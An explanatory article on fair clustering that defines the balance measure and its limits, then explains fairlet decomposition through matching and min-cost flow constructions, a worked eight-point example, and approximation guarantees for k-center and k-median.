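# Fairlet decomposition for fair clustering, and why it is hard to build into end-to-end deep learning

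## What is fair clustering, and what does balance measure?

Clustering sorts items into groups, or clusters, so that items in the same cluster resemble one another. The algorithm uses only the items and some measure of the distance between them, without any correct groups given in advance. Companies use clustering to divide customers into market segments, and planners use it to decide which school or fire station serves which streets. Fair clustering also requires every cluster to contain an acceptable mix of the protected groups in the data. A protected group is the set of people or items that share one value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. The first method for fair clustering was fairlet decomposition, which divides the data into tiny groups that each have an acceptable mix and then clusters those groups without splitting them. Fairlet decomposition is hard to combine with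 deep clustering, in which a neural network learns the features and the clusters at the same time.

### The cost of a clustering

Let $X$ be a set of points and $d(x,y)$ the distance between two of them. A clustering consists of a set $S$ of at most $k$ centres and an assignment $\phi$, which sends each point $x$ to a centre $\phi(x)$. The points that share a centre form a cluster. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, a critique of the field, write the three usual costs in this form:

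- k-center: $\max_{x \in X} d(x,\phi(x))$
- k-median: $\sum_{x \in X} d(x,\phi(x))$
- k-means: $\sum_{x \in X} d(x,\phi(x))^2$

The task is to choose $S$ and $\phi$ to minimize the cost. Three points at distances 1, 1 and 4 from their centre have a k-center cost of 4, a k-median cost of 6 and a k-means cost of 18. If the centres are schools and the points are children, the k-center cost is the longest journey any child makes, while the k-median cost is the sum of all the journeys. K-means squares the distances, so a few distant points can add a lot to the cost. Its centre is normally the average of the cluster's points, which need not be a data point.

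### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

None of these formulas contains sex or race, but leaving such attributes out of the data does not ensure a fair clustering, because other features carry much of the same information. A clothing company that clusters adults by height and weight will get some mostly male clusters and some mostly female ones, even if it never recorded anyone's sex. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) cites a case from college admissions in which Lee and co-authors removed race from a decision support system. The pool of top-ranked students became less diverse, and its academic merit did not improve.

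*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018; first presented at NIPS 2017), the paper that founded the field, reports the same thing for clustering. The researchers ran ordinary k-center and k-median algorithms on three public datasets: diabetes patients, customers of a Portuguese bank, and people in the 1994 US census. The algorithms were given only numeric features such as age or hours worked, not the sensitive attribute, which was marital status in the bank data and sex in the other two datasets. In four of the six combinations of dataset and algorithm, the larger values of $k$ produced at least one cluster with members of only one group. K-median on the bank data produced three such clusters once $k$ reached 12. Some of these clusters may be single outliers, which can only contain one group. Still, an algorithm without access to the sensitive attribute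 cannot prevent single-group clusters, so a fair algorithm has to use it.

### Disparate impact as the motive

Chierichetti and colleagues based their idea of fairness on the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which they trace to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Under this doctrine, decisions must not fall disproportionately on one protected group, even if the decision-maker never looks at race or sex. The best-known numerical test is the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, which regulators treat as evidence of adverse impact because it is below 0.8.

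The four-fifths rule is a small part of disparate impact doctrine, though computer scientists often write as if it were the whole. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that an employer can still defend a practice with a large disparity as a business necessity. Passing a ratio test is therefore not the same as passing a legal test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also approved a final rule that rescinds the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported before the vote that the commission's abstract leaves other agencies free to keep applying them. These legal limits don't affect the mathematics of balance, but they mean that its use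 as a measure of fairness has to be justified mainly on other grounds.

### Balance

The algorithms literature calls protected groups colours. For a set $Y$ of red and blue points, Chierichetti and colleagues define

$$\text{balance}(Y) = \min\left(\frac{\text{red}(Y)}{\text{blue}(Y)}, \frac{\text{blue}(Y)}{\text{red}(Y)}\right),$$

where red(Y) and blue(Y) are the numbers of points of each colour. Put simply, balance is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. A cluster of 5 red and 5 blue points has balance 1. A cluster of 8 and 2 has balance 2/8, or 0.25, and a cluster of 10 and 0 has balance 0. The balance of a whole clustering is the lowest value among its clusters, so a clustering made of these three has balance 0, however well mixed the first one is. A fair clustering problem then sets a threshold $t$ and asks for the cheapest clustering with balance at least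 $t$.

The threshold $t$ can be no higher than the balance of the full dataset. The three clusters above contain 23 red and 7 blue points, so the full set has balance 7/23, about 0.30, and no clustering of these 30 points can have a higher balance. To see why, suppose every cluster has balance at least $t$. Then each cluster has at least $t$ times as many blue points as red, and adding up the clusters gives the same inequality for the whole dataset. The same holds with the colours swapped, so the dataset itself must have balance at least $t$. One cluster can be more balanced than the dataset, as the 5-and-5 cluster is, but only if another is less balanced.

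A clustering reaches the maximum balance, that of the whole dataset, only if every cluster has exactly the dataset's color ratio. This may be impossible with a fixed number of clusters, because points cannot be divided. For example, three red and two blue points have balance 2/3, but the best way to split them into two clusters is to put one red and one blue point in the first and two red and one blue in the second, which gives a balance of 1/2.

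Because of the ceiling, a balance figure means little without the balance of the dataset. Take a dataset of 80 men and 20 women and a cluster with 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Its balance is only 0.25, yet it contains half of each group, so an offer made to everyone in the cluster reaches men and women at the same rate. The four-fifths rule compares these rates, while balance compares counts, but the two agree when the groups are equally large. In that case, if every cluster has balance 0.8 or more, an offer made to everyone in any set of whole clusters reaches each group at no less than four-fifths of the other's rate. Mantuano and colleagues handle unequal groups by setting the target balance to $(1-\lambda)$ times that of the dataset, where the user picks a tolerance $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

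With more than two groups, they take the lowest ratio between any two groups in a cluster, which is the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest. A cluster with 3, 5 and 4 members from three groups has balance 3/5. The same ceiling argument applies. Vakilian (2026), in *Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings*, expresses the same condition with the inverse ratio, so no group may outnumber another by more than a chosen factor, which is 1 divided by the required balance.

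*Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) describes another generalization, which only caps the share of a cluster that any single group may take up. For two groups, a cap is equivalent to a balance threshold, because limiting one group's share guarantees the other a minimum share. This equivalence fails for three groups. For example, a cluster with 5, 5 and 0 members from the three groups respects a cap of one half but has a balance of 0.

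### Why a point may have to leave its nearest centre

In ordinary clustering, the centres determine the assignment $\phi$. Each point goes to the nearest centre, because any other choice increases the clustering objective. Under a balance requirement, some points may have to go to a farther centre.

For example, if two red points lie on a line at 0 and 1 and two blue points lie at 10 and 11, ordinary k-median with $k=2$ produces the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11}. When the centres are data points, the total distance from points to their centres is 2, but both clusters have balance 0. To get balance 1 with two clusters, each red point must share a cluster with a blue one, as in {0, 10} and {1, 11}. With centres at 0 and 11, the points at 10 and 1 are each assigned to a centre ten units away, although the other centre is one unit away. The total distance rises from 2 to 20, and the ratio between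 the fair and ordinary totals grows without limit as the two colours move further apart.

Chierichetti and colleagues illustrate this with a similar picture of six points. A list of centres therefore no longer determines a fair clustering. The algorithm must also assign the points to clusters, and it must consider all of them together, because whether a red point may join a cluster depends on which other points are in it.

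### What balance does not measure

Balance depends only on counts, not distances, so in the example above a clustering that assigns people to clusters far across the map still gets the maximum balance of 1. Dickerson and colleagues apply this to school assignment. When two racial groups live in different parts of a city, mixing every school can mean long journeys for most children, and if the journeys are long enough, both groups are worse off than under the segregated assignment.

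They turn the complaint into a small theorem. Each person's welfare is $3r$ minus the distance to the centre, plus $3r$ times the balance of the cluster, where $r$ is a unit of distance. In one of two regions, mixing the groups means a distance of $7r$, and in the other it never takes more than $2r$. Mixing in both regions or in neither gives each group an average welfare of at most $2r$, while mixing only in the second gives at least $3r$. This result depends on the weights, and someone who valued mixing ten times as much would want it in both regions. But the example shows that a single threshold for all clusters can be the wrong rule even for people who care about mixing.

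Balance also does not measure how far each group's points are from their assigned centres. The same paper constructs a dataset with two optimal clusterings that have equal balance and about the same total clustering cost. One assigns the red points to distant centres and keeps the blue points close to theirs, and the other does the reverse. Researchers usually report the increase in clustering cost due to fairness as a single total, which hides this difference. The difference can affect anomaly detection, because analysts often flag points far from their centre. If a fair clustering has moved mainly red points to distant centres, mainly red points will be flagged.

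Balance does not account for how the clusters are used. Suppose a dataset has 60 red and 60 blue people, and the clusters are 40 red with 20 blue and 20 red with 40 blue, so the balance is 0.5. If an advertiser shows a well-paid job to the first cluster and a badly paid one to the second, two thirds of the red group and one third of the blue group see the better-paid job. Swapping the advertisements reverses the advantage but doesn't change the balance. If an employer then picks individuals from a cluster, the people picked need not have the same mix of red and blue as the cluster.

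### Rival notions, and the case for balance

Other definitions of fairness address some of these gaps. Individual fairness dispenses with protected groups and asks, in the version that Vakilian describes, that each point have a centre within a radius that depends on its own neighbourhood. Social fairness looks at the average cost that each group $X_g$ bears and minimizes the largest of these averages,

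$$\max_g \frac{1}{|X_g|} \sum_{x \in X_g} d(x,\phi(x))^p,$$

with $p=1$ for k-median and $p=2$ for k-means. Proportional fairness, as Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, explain it, requires that no group of $n/k$ of the $n$ points (rounded up) could name an alternative centre that is closer to every one of them, by more than a set factor, than any centre the clustering chose.

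Each definition also misses some forms of unfairness. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) observes that a socially fair clustering can leave only one group in each cluster. *UniFair* (Karra, Papanikou and colleagues, 2026) adds that two groups can have similar clustering costs while one lies much nearer the boundaries between clusters, so that small errors in the data reassign its members more often.

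The argument for balance is that when a decision applies to a whole cluster, everyone in it gets the same treatment, so the makeup of the cluster determines whom the decision affects. Zhang and colleagues, who are otherwise critics, grant that if each group is proportionally represented in every cluster, any such decision affects the groups in proportion, even if nobody knows in advance what the decision will be. This holds in full only when balance is at its maximum, as the job advertisements show, and weakens as the required balance drops.

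Balance is also very easy to check, because an auditor only has to count the members of each group in each cluster and doesn't need to know the distances or the algorithm. The best possible balance is just as easy to calculate from the group sizes, apart from rounding. The lowest possible social cost, by contrast, is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known algorithm finds it efficiently on every dataset. In *Check, Please*, He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) proved that for one proportional notion, even checking a finished clustering is coNP-complete, which rules out an efficient general test unless P = NP. Cookson and colleagues found a dataset on which no choice of centres satisfies the proportional notion described above for any factor below 2.1508.

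*Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) describes balance as the most commonly used fairness measure in clustering, and this simplicity is probably why. Also, if two separate clusters each have balance at least $t$, so does the cluster formed by merging them. The ceiling argument already used this property, and fairlets depend on it.

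## How do fairlets turn fair clustering into ordinary clustering?

Merging clusters that meet a required balance gives a cluster that also meets it, so a fair clustering algorithm can start from very small balanced sets and combine them freely. Chierichetti and colleagues named these sets fairlets and built a two-step method on them. The first step uses the points' colours to form the fairlets. The second step is ordinary clustering, which doesn't use colour, so the balance requirement adds difficulty only to the first step.

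### What counts as a fairlet

Let $b$ and $r$ be whole numbers with no common factor and $b \le r$, and suppose the dataset has balance at least $b/r$. Backurs, Indyk and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Fair Clustering*, define a fairlet decomposition with ratio $b:r$ as a division of the dataset into sets such that

- every point belongs to exactly one set,
- every set has at most $b+r$ points, and
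- every set has balance at least $b/r$.

Each set is a fairlet. With a ratio of 1:1, every fairlet is a pair of one red point and one blue point. With a ratio of 1:2, a fairlet is either such a pair or a group of three, with two points of one colour and one of the other.

*On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (Bercea, Groß and colleagues, 2018) replaces the size limit with the condition that a fairlet cannot be split into smaller balanced sets. If every cluster must have two red points for every three blue ones, a cluster of four red and six blue points splits into two fairlets, each with two red and three blue points, which cannot be split further.

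The ratio $b:r$ can be the dataset's own ratio, but a less demanding one is often a better choice. The earlier example has 23 red and 7 blue points, and because 23 and 7 have no common factor, the only set with exactly that ratio is the whole dataset. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* gives an example with 999 red and 1,001 blue points. That dataset is almost perfectly balanced, but requiring its exact ratio puts all 2,000 points in a single fairlet and therefore a single cluster.

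### Why a decomposition always exists

Suppose there are $R$ red and $B$ blue points, with $B \le R$ and $B/R \ge b/r$. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that fairlets exist by building them in three stages.

1. As long as the red surplus $R-B$ is at least $r-b$, take out any $r$ red points and any $b$ blue points as one fairlet. The points left over still have balance at least $b/r$, because $Br \ge Rb$ implies $(B-b)r \ge (R-r)b$.
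2. Once the surplus is smaller than $r-b$, take out $b$ blue points and $b+(R-B)$ red points. This set has fewer than $b+r$ points, and its balance is above $b/r$. The remaining points include equally many of each colour.
3. Pair off the remaining points, one red with one blue.

If the target is the dataset's own ratio, the first stage alone uses all the points. With a lower target, fewer than $b$ blue points may be left at the second stage. In that case, fewer than $r$ red points are also left, and the remaining points form one fairlet.

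A target of 1:4 works well for the 23 red and 7 blue points. The first stage removes five fairlets of four red points and one blue, which leaves three red and two blue. Red now exceeds blue by 1, which is less than $r-b=3$, so the second stage removes two red points and one blue. The remaining red point and blue point form the last fairlet. This gives seven fairlets, while the exact ratio allowed only one.

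Any union of these fairlets has balance at least 1/4, because the inequalities for the separate fairlets add up, as in the ceiling argument. The union can be better balanced than its parts. For example, merging a fairlet of four red points and one blue with a fairlet of one red and four blue gives five of each. Vakilian, whose algorithm does not use fairlets, also uses the fact that unions preserve this lower bound on balance to show that some fair assignment to a given set of centres has a low clustering objective.

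The same construction splits any single cluster with balance at least $b/r$ into fairlets, so the best fair clustering is itself a union of fairlets. An algorithm that only combines fairlets can in principle find that clustering, but only if it starts with suitable ones. The existence proof doesn't show how to choose them, because it groups arbitrary red and blue points without considering distance, so a fairlet could contain points that are far apart.

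### The procedure

The full method adds distances and consists of five steps.

1. Divide the dataset into fairlets $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ whose points lie close together.
2. Choose a representative $y_j$ for each fairlet $Y_j$, usually one of its own points.
3. Replace each fairlet with copies of its representative, one copy for each point in the fairlet.
4. Run any ordinary clustering algorithm on the copies, with the desired number of clusters $k$.
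5. Send every point to the centre that its representative received.

The copies in step 3 weight each representative by the size of its fairlet. If a fairlet has five points and its representative is at distance 3 from its nearest centre, the fairlet adds about 15 to the k-median objective, not 3. Without the weights, the k-median algorithm would treat a fairlet of five points like a pair. All copies of a representative lie in the same place, so they have the same nearest centre and the fairlet stays in one cluster. For k-center the copies make no difference, because the objective depends only on the largest distance.

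In step 4, Chierichetti and colleagues used two standard algorithms unchanged. For k-center they chose Gonzalez's greedy method, which picks one starting centre and then repeatedly adds the point farthest from all existing centres. For k-median they chose a local search that swaps a centre for another point whenever the swap lowers the clustering cost. Mantuano and colleagues contrast fairlets with coresets, which are small summaries of a dataset that also speed up clustering. Unlike fairlets, coresets do not preserve fairness, so they still need a fair clustering algorithm afterwards.

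After step 5, choosing a better centre for each cluster can lower the cost further without changing the balance.

### How much the detour through representatives costs

Let $y(x)$ be the representative of point $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the centre to which both of them go. The triangle inequality states that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

$$d(x,c(x)) \le d(x,y(x)) + d(y(x),c(x)).$$

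Summing over all points gives the bound for k-median:

$$\sum_{x \in X} d(x,c(x)) \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_{x \in X} d(x,y(x))}_{\text{fairlet cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} |Y_j|\, d(y_j,c(y_j))}_{\text{cost of clustering the representatives}}$$

For k-center, the largest distance from a point to its centre is at most the largest distance from a point to its representative plus the largest distance from a representative to its centre. In both cases, the total cost is at most the fairlet cost plus the cost of clustering the representatives. If both parts are small, the fair clustering also has a low cost, which allows fair clustering to be treated as two separate problems.

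Both the conference paper by Chierichetti and colleagues and its full version state this result as an equality, but the proof in the full version gives only the inequality. The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose a fairlet has points at 0 and 4 on a line, its representative is the point at 0, and the centre is at 3. The true cost is $3+1=4$. The fairlet cost is 4, and two copies of the representative at distance 3 add 6, so the bound is 10. The two sides are equal only when every representative lies on a shortest route from each of its points to the centre. An upper bound is enough for a worst-case guarantee, but it does not determine which of two sets of fairlets will lead to the lower-cost clustering.

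K-means is different, because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality. If two stretches of length 1 lie end to end, their squares add up to 2, while the square of the whole is 4. But an exact equality does hold if the representative is the average $\mu_j$ of the fairlet's points. Bercea and colleagues use the identity

$$\sum_{x \in Y_j} \lVert x-c \rVert^2 = \sum_{x \in Y_j} \lVert x-\mu_j \rVert^2 + |Y_j|\,\lVert \mu_j-c \rVert^2.$$

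For points at 0 and 4 and a centre at 5, the left side is $25+1=26$. The average is 2, so the right side is $4+4+2\cdot 9$, also 26. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same split for pairs of one red and one blue point, and shows that it becomes an inequality again for more general distances.

Even an exact split does not make the two-step method optimal. The first step minimizes the fairlet cost but ignores where the representatives end up, and fairlets with a slightly higher cost may have representatives that are much easier to cluster. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with four points from each group and two clusters. The minimum-cost fairlets lead to a k-means cost of 10.22, and a different matching of the same points lowers it to 9.82, with balance 1 in both cases.

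As the number of clusters $k$ grows, the cost of clustering the representatives falls, reaching zero once each representative can be its own centre, but the fairlet cost stays the same. In the experiments of Chierichetti and colleagues, which required a balance of at least 0.5, the cost of the fair clustering approached the fairlet cost as $k$ grew. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* also found that the fairlet cost dominated the total in its k-center tests. So for large $k$, a better clustering algorithm in step 4 would reduce the total cost only slightly, and most of the possible reduction would come from better fairlets.

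### Ratio 1:1 as a matching problem

When there are equally many red and blue points and every cluster must have balance 1, each fairlet is a pair of one red point and one blue point. The possible pairs form a graph with an edge between every red point and every blue point, labeled with their distance. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every point exactly once, so each perfect matching is a fairlet decomposition and vice versa.

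For k-median, either point of a pair can be the representative, and the pair's total distance to it is the distance between the two points. By the triangle inequality, no third point would make this total smaller. The optimal fairlets are therefore the perfect matching with the smallest total distance, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time.

The cost of this matching is also a lower bound on the cost of any clustering with balance 1, however many clusters it has. Each cluster in such a clustering has as many red points as blue, so they can be paired up within the cluster. For a red point $u$ paired with a blue point $v$ in a cluster with centre $c$, the triangle inequality gives $d(u,c)+d(v,c) \ge d(u,v)$. The pairs form a perfect matching, so summing over them shows that the clustering's cost is at least the cost of that matching, and therefore at least the minimum cost of a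 perfect matching.

For k-center, the goal is to make the longest edge in the matching as short as possible. Chierichetti and colleagues pick a threshold $\tau$, keep only the edges of length $\tau$ or less, and test whether the remaining graph has a perfect matching. The smallest $\tau$ that works must equal the distance between some red point and some blue point. Raising $\tau$ only adds edges, so if one threshold allows a perfect matching, every larger one does too, and the algorithm can use binary search. With 1,000 points of each colour there are a million distances, but about 20 tests are enough.

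Choosing the shortest possible edges is not quite right for k-center, because two points in a cluster of radius $\rho$ can be up to $2\rho$ apart even though a point halfway between them is close to both. Bercea and colleagues therefore search the whole dataset for the best representative of each possible pair, the point whose larger distance to the two is smallest, and run the threshold search on these distances instead.

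### Ratio 1:t' as a flow problem

Matching no longer works when the required balance is $1/t'$ for a whole number $t'$ above 1. One fairlet may consist of a red point with several blue ones, and another of a blue point with several red ones, and it isn't clear in advance where each kind is needed. Chierichetti and colleagues solve this with minimum-cost flow, a standard problem in which some nodes of a network supply units of a good and others demand them. Each edge has a direction, a capacity and a cost per unit, and the task is to meet all the demands at the lowest total cost.

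The network has a node for every point, $t'$ copies of each of these nodes, and two extra nodes, $\beta$ on the blue side and $\rho$ on the red side. Every blue point supplies one unit of flow and every red point demands one. The node $\beta$ supplies as many units as there are red points, and $\rho$ demands as many as there are blue points, so total supply equals total demand. For k-median, the edges are as follows.

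| Edge | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| from a blue point to each of its copies | 1 | 0 |
| from a copy of blue point $v$ to a copy of red point $u$ | 1 | $d(u,v)$ |
| from each copy of a red point to that point | 1 | 0 |
| from $\beta$ to each blue point | $t'-1$ | 0 |
| from each red point to $\rho$ | $t'-1$ | 0 |
| from $\beta$ directly to $\rho$ | size of the smaller group | 0 |

Only units that cross from a blue copy to a red copy cost anything. Each such unit links a blue point to a red one. A blue point has its own unit to send and can get up to $t'-1$ more from $\beta$, so it has between 1 and $t'$ links. A red point must keep one unit and can pass up to $t'-1$ on to $\rho$, so it too has between 1 and $t'$ links. (These limits would hold even without the copies, which mainly make them visible.)

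In a fairlet with one red and three blue points, each blue point sends its own unit to the red point, which keeps one and passes two to $\rho$. In a fairlet with one blue and three red points, $\beta$ gives the blue point two extra units, and the blue point sends one unit to each red point. $\beta$ sends any remaining units directly to $\rho$ at no cost.

Because all supplies, demands and capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow sends a whole number of units along every edge. The links in this flow form stars, in which one central point is linked to all the others and the others are linked only to it. To see why, suppose a blue point $v$ and a red point $u$ are linked and each also has another link. If we remove the link between them, both still have at least one. In the network, $\beta$ sends one unit less to $v$, $u$ sends one unit less to $\rho$, and the spare unit goes along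 the zero-cost edge from $\beta$ to $\rho$. All demands are still met, and the total cost drops by $d(u,v)$, which is positive if we assume that no two points lie in exactly the same place. The original flow therefore did not have minimum cost. So every link in a minimum-cost flow has at least one end with no other link, which means the links form stars.

Each star has one point of one colour and between 1 and $t'$ points of the other, so its balance is at least $1/t'$ and it is a valid fairlet. A star has one link fewer than it has points, so the number of fairlets equals the number of points minus the number of links. This number is also the flow on the edge from $\beta$ to $\rho$.

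The central point of each star serves as the representative, so the cost of the flow equals the total distance from all points to their representatives. But another point may be a better representative, because the flow counts only distances between red and blue points. If two red points lie close together and their blue partner is farther away, choosing one of the red points would give a smaller total distance. For this and other reasons, the fairlets found by the flow only approximately minimize the total distance.

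For k-center, the network stays the same but the costs change. A link has cost 1 if its two points are within a threshold distance $\tau$ of each other and is forbidden otherwise. The algorithm searches for the smallest $\tau$ at which a flow exists that uses only permitted links. Because all permitted links have the same cost, the minimum-cost flow uses the fewest links and so produces the most fairlets.

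A smaller network is enough if every fairlet must have exactly one red point and $t'$ blue ones. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* uses a network in which a source sends one unit to each blue point, each blue point passes its unit to a red point within the threshold, and each red point can forward up to $t'$ units to a sink. If every red point forwards $t'$ units, the fairlets are complete. Bercea and colleagues propose a similar network for looser requirements too, but under those requirements it can leave a red point without a blue partner. The larger network prevents this because every point in it has at least one link.

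Backurs and colleagues point out that these constructions cover only ratios of the form $1:t'$. If a dataset has nine red points for every ten blue ones, the user must either drop some blue points to reach 1:1 or accept a guaranteed balance of only 1/2.

### Eight points on a line

A small example shows all the steps. Four red points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and four blue points at 3, 11, 12 and 13. The task is k-median with two clusters.

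If we ignore colour, the clusters with the smallest total distance to their centres are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13}. With centres at 1 and 11, the distances in each cluster sum to $1+0+1+2=4$, so the total is 8. The left cluster has three red points and one blue, and the right cluster has one red and three blue, so the balance is 1/3.

**Balance 1: the fairlets.** There are 24 ways to match the red points with the blue ones. In six of them, the red point at 10 goes with the blue point at 3, and the total distance is 40. In the other 18, the total is always 26. One of these is

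- 0 with 3, at distance 3,
- 1 with 11, at distance 10,
- 2 with 12, at distance 10,
- 10 with 13, at distance 3.

No clustering with balance 1 can therefore cost less than 26, however many clusters it has. The k-center search would return the same matching. At a threshold of 9, the red points at 0 and 1 can each be matched only with the blue point at 3, so no perfect matching exists. At a threshold of 10, the matching above is the only perfect one.

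To form the clusters for balance 1, we represent each pair by its red point, which gives two copies each of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The best two clusters are {0, 1, 2}, with centre 1, and {10}. They cost $2\cdot 1+2\cdot 0+2\cdot 1=4$, so the bound on the total is $26+4=30$.

Each blue point is then assigned to the same cluster as its red partner. This gives the clusters {0, 1, 2, 3, 11, 12} and {10, 13}, both with equal numbers of red and blue points. With the centres still at 1 and 10, the first cluster has a cost of $1+0+1+2+10+11=25$ and the second has a cost of 3, for a total of 28. Moving the first centre from 1 to 2 lowers that cluster's cost to $2+1+0+1+9+10=23$. The final total is 26, which equals the lower limit, so this clustering is optimal among fair clusterings. Its cost is more than three times that of the clustering that ignored colour.

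**Balance 1/2: the fairlets.** With $t'=2$, the blue point at 3 can take at most two of the three red points on the left. The third red point has to cross the gap to a blue point on the right. One cheapest flow has five links:

- 0 and 1 with 3, at distances 3 and 2,
- 2 with 11, at distance 9,
- 10 with 12 and 13, at distances 2 and 3.

The total is 19. Eight points with five links make three fairlets, {0, 1, 3}, {2, 11} and {10, 12, 13}.

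For balance 1/2, the representatives are three copies of 3, three copies of 10 and, for the pair, two copies of 11. The best two-cluster solution leaves 3 on its own and puts 11 with 10, at a cost of $2\cdot 1=2$. The bound is therefore $19+2=21$. The actual clusters are {0, 1, 3}, with balance 1/2, and {2, 10, 11, 12, 13}, with balance 2/3. With their best centres, 1 and 11, they cost $1+0+2=3$ and $9+1+0+1+2=13$.

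The total is 16, the lowest possible for any clustering with balance 1/2 or more. With the required balance halved, fairness adds 8 to the total instead of 18.

This result depended on luck in how a tie was broken, however. Another flow also costs 19 but pairs the red point at 0 with the point at 13, across the gap, giving the fairlets {1, 2, 3}, {0, 13} and {10, 11, 12}. If 13 represents its pair, the clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {0, 10, 11, 12, 13}, at a cost of $2+15=17$. The two sets of fairlets have the same cost in the first step, so the difference between them appears only after clustering.

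## How close to optimal are fairlet clusterings?

The fairlet method guarantees the required balance exactly, but it guarantees the cost only up to a factor. Every cluster is a union of fairlets, so it meets the balance threshold on any dataset and with any clustering algorithm in the second step. Vakilian points out that exactness matters most in small clusters, where an error of a single point can remove a whole group. The approximation factor is a proved upper limit on the ratio of the method's cost to that of the lowest-cost clustering with the required balance and no more clusters. With a factor of 3, the method's clustering costs at most three times as much.

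Let OPT be the lowest cost of any fair clustering. No known algorithm computes OPT efficiently on every dataset, so the proofs use two lower bounds on it. The lowest cost of an ordinary clustering is at most OPT because the balance requirement only rules clusterings out. The lowest fairlet cost is also at most OPT, because an optimal fair clustering splits into fairlets whose total cost is exactly OPT when each takes its cluster's centre as its representative. The method's cost is at most the fairlet cost plus the cost of clustering the representatives, so each approximation factor is a sum of two terms.

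### Factors of 3 and 4 for k-center

Gonzalez's greedy method returns an ordinary k-center clustering whose cost is at most twice the minimum, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP. Running it on the representatives therefore adds at most 2·OPT. If the fairlet cost is at most OPT, the total is at most 3·OPT, which matches the factor Chierichetti and colleagues state for ratio 1:1.

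The proof relies on the longest edge of the best matching being no longer than OPT, which isn't always true. For example, with red points at 0, 1 and 5, blue points at 6, 9 and 10, and a single cluster, the best centre is 5. The farthest points are 5 away from it, so OPT is 5. But the red points at 0 and 1 can't both be matched with the blue point at 6, so one of them is matched with a blue point at least 8 away.

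Bercea and colleagues noticed that two points in the same cluster can be up to 2·OPT apart, so the plain matching guarantees only a factor of 2 + 2 = 4. They restore the factor of 3 by modifying the search to give each pair the best representative from the whole dataset. In the example, the point at 5 can represent both pairs, (0, 6) and (1, 9), which lowers the fairlet cost from 8 to 5.

For a required balance of $1/t'$, the fairlets come from the flow network. The best fair clustering splits into stars with one point of one colour and at most $t'$ of the other, and all points of a star lie within 2·OPT of each other. The threshold search therefore succeeds at a threshold of 2·OPT or less, so every point is within 2·OPT of the central point of its star. Gonzalez's method adds another 2·OPT, for an approximation factor of 4. The modified search doesn't help here, because each pair in a star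 may have a different best representative, but all the star's points must share one.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 2 for fair k-center. The same limit holds for ordinary k-center, and the fair problem is at least as hard. If every point in an ordinary k-center problem gets a copy of the other colour at the same location, keeping each pair together makes any clustering fair without increasing its radius.

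### Factors for k-median

Let $\beta$ now stand for the approximation factor of the k-median algorithm used in the second step. Chierichetti and colleagues based their guarantees on an algorithm with $\beta=1+\sqrt3+\varepsilon$, or about 2.73, where the user can make $\varepsilon>0$ as small as desired, but smaller values lengthen the running time. The cost of a minimum-cost perfect matching is at most that of any clustering with balance 1, so for ratio 1:1 the fairlets add 1 to $\beta$ and the total factor is $2+\sqrt3+\varepsilon$, about 3.73.

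For ratio $1:t'$ their factor is $t'+1+\sqrt3+\varepsilon$. The $t'$ comes from the way the flow counts distances. Suppose a star in the best fair clustering has one red point $u$ and $s \le t'$ blue points $v_1,\dots,v_s$, and the cluster's centre is $c$. The flow pays for every link from $u$ to a blue point, so it may count the distance from $u$ to the centre $s$ times:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} d(u,v_i) \;\le\; s\,d(u,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{s} d(v_i,c) \;\le\; t'\Big(d(u,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{s} d(v_i,c)\Big).$$

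Summing over all stars shows that the minimum-cost flow has cost at most $t'$·OPT. The overall approximation factor is about 4.73 when $t'$ is 2 and 12.73 when $t'$ is 10. So the guarantee weakens as the balance requirement gets looser, even though loosening it cannot raise OPT.

### Which point should represent a fairlet?

These k-median factors depend on the assumption, which the 2017 paper does not discuss, that the best clustering of the representatives has cost at most OPT. Each representative appears once for every point in its fairlet, so a badly placed one counts several times. Suppose a blue point lies at its cluster's centre and its red partner lies 6 away. In an ordinary clustering, the two points have a total cost of 6. In the clustering of representatives, the pair's cost is 12 if the red point represents it, because that point is counted twice, and 0 if the blue point does.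 With many such pairs, whose red points lie in different directions around the same centre, always choosing the red point doubles the second term of the bound.

Backurs and colleagues prove a bound that holds whichever point of a fairlet is chosen as its representative. A fairlet has at most $r+b$ points, so the clustering cost of the representatives' copies is at most $r+b$ times that of the original points. The resulting approximation factor is $\alpha+(r+b)\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the approximation factor of the fairlets. For an optimal 1:1 matching, this gives $1+2\beta$ instead of $1+\beta$.

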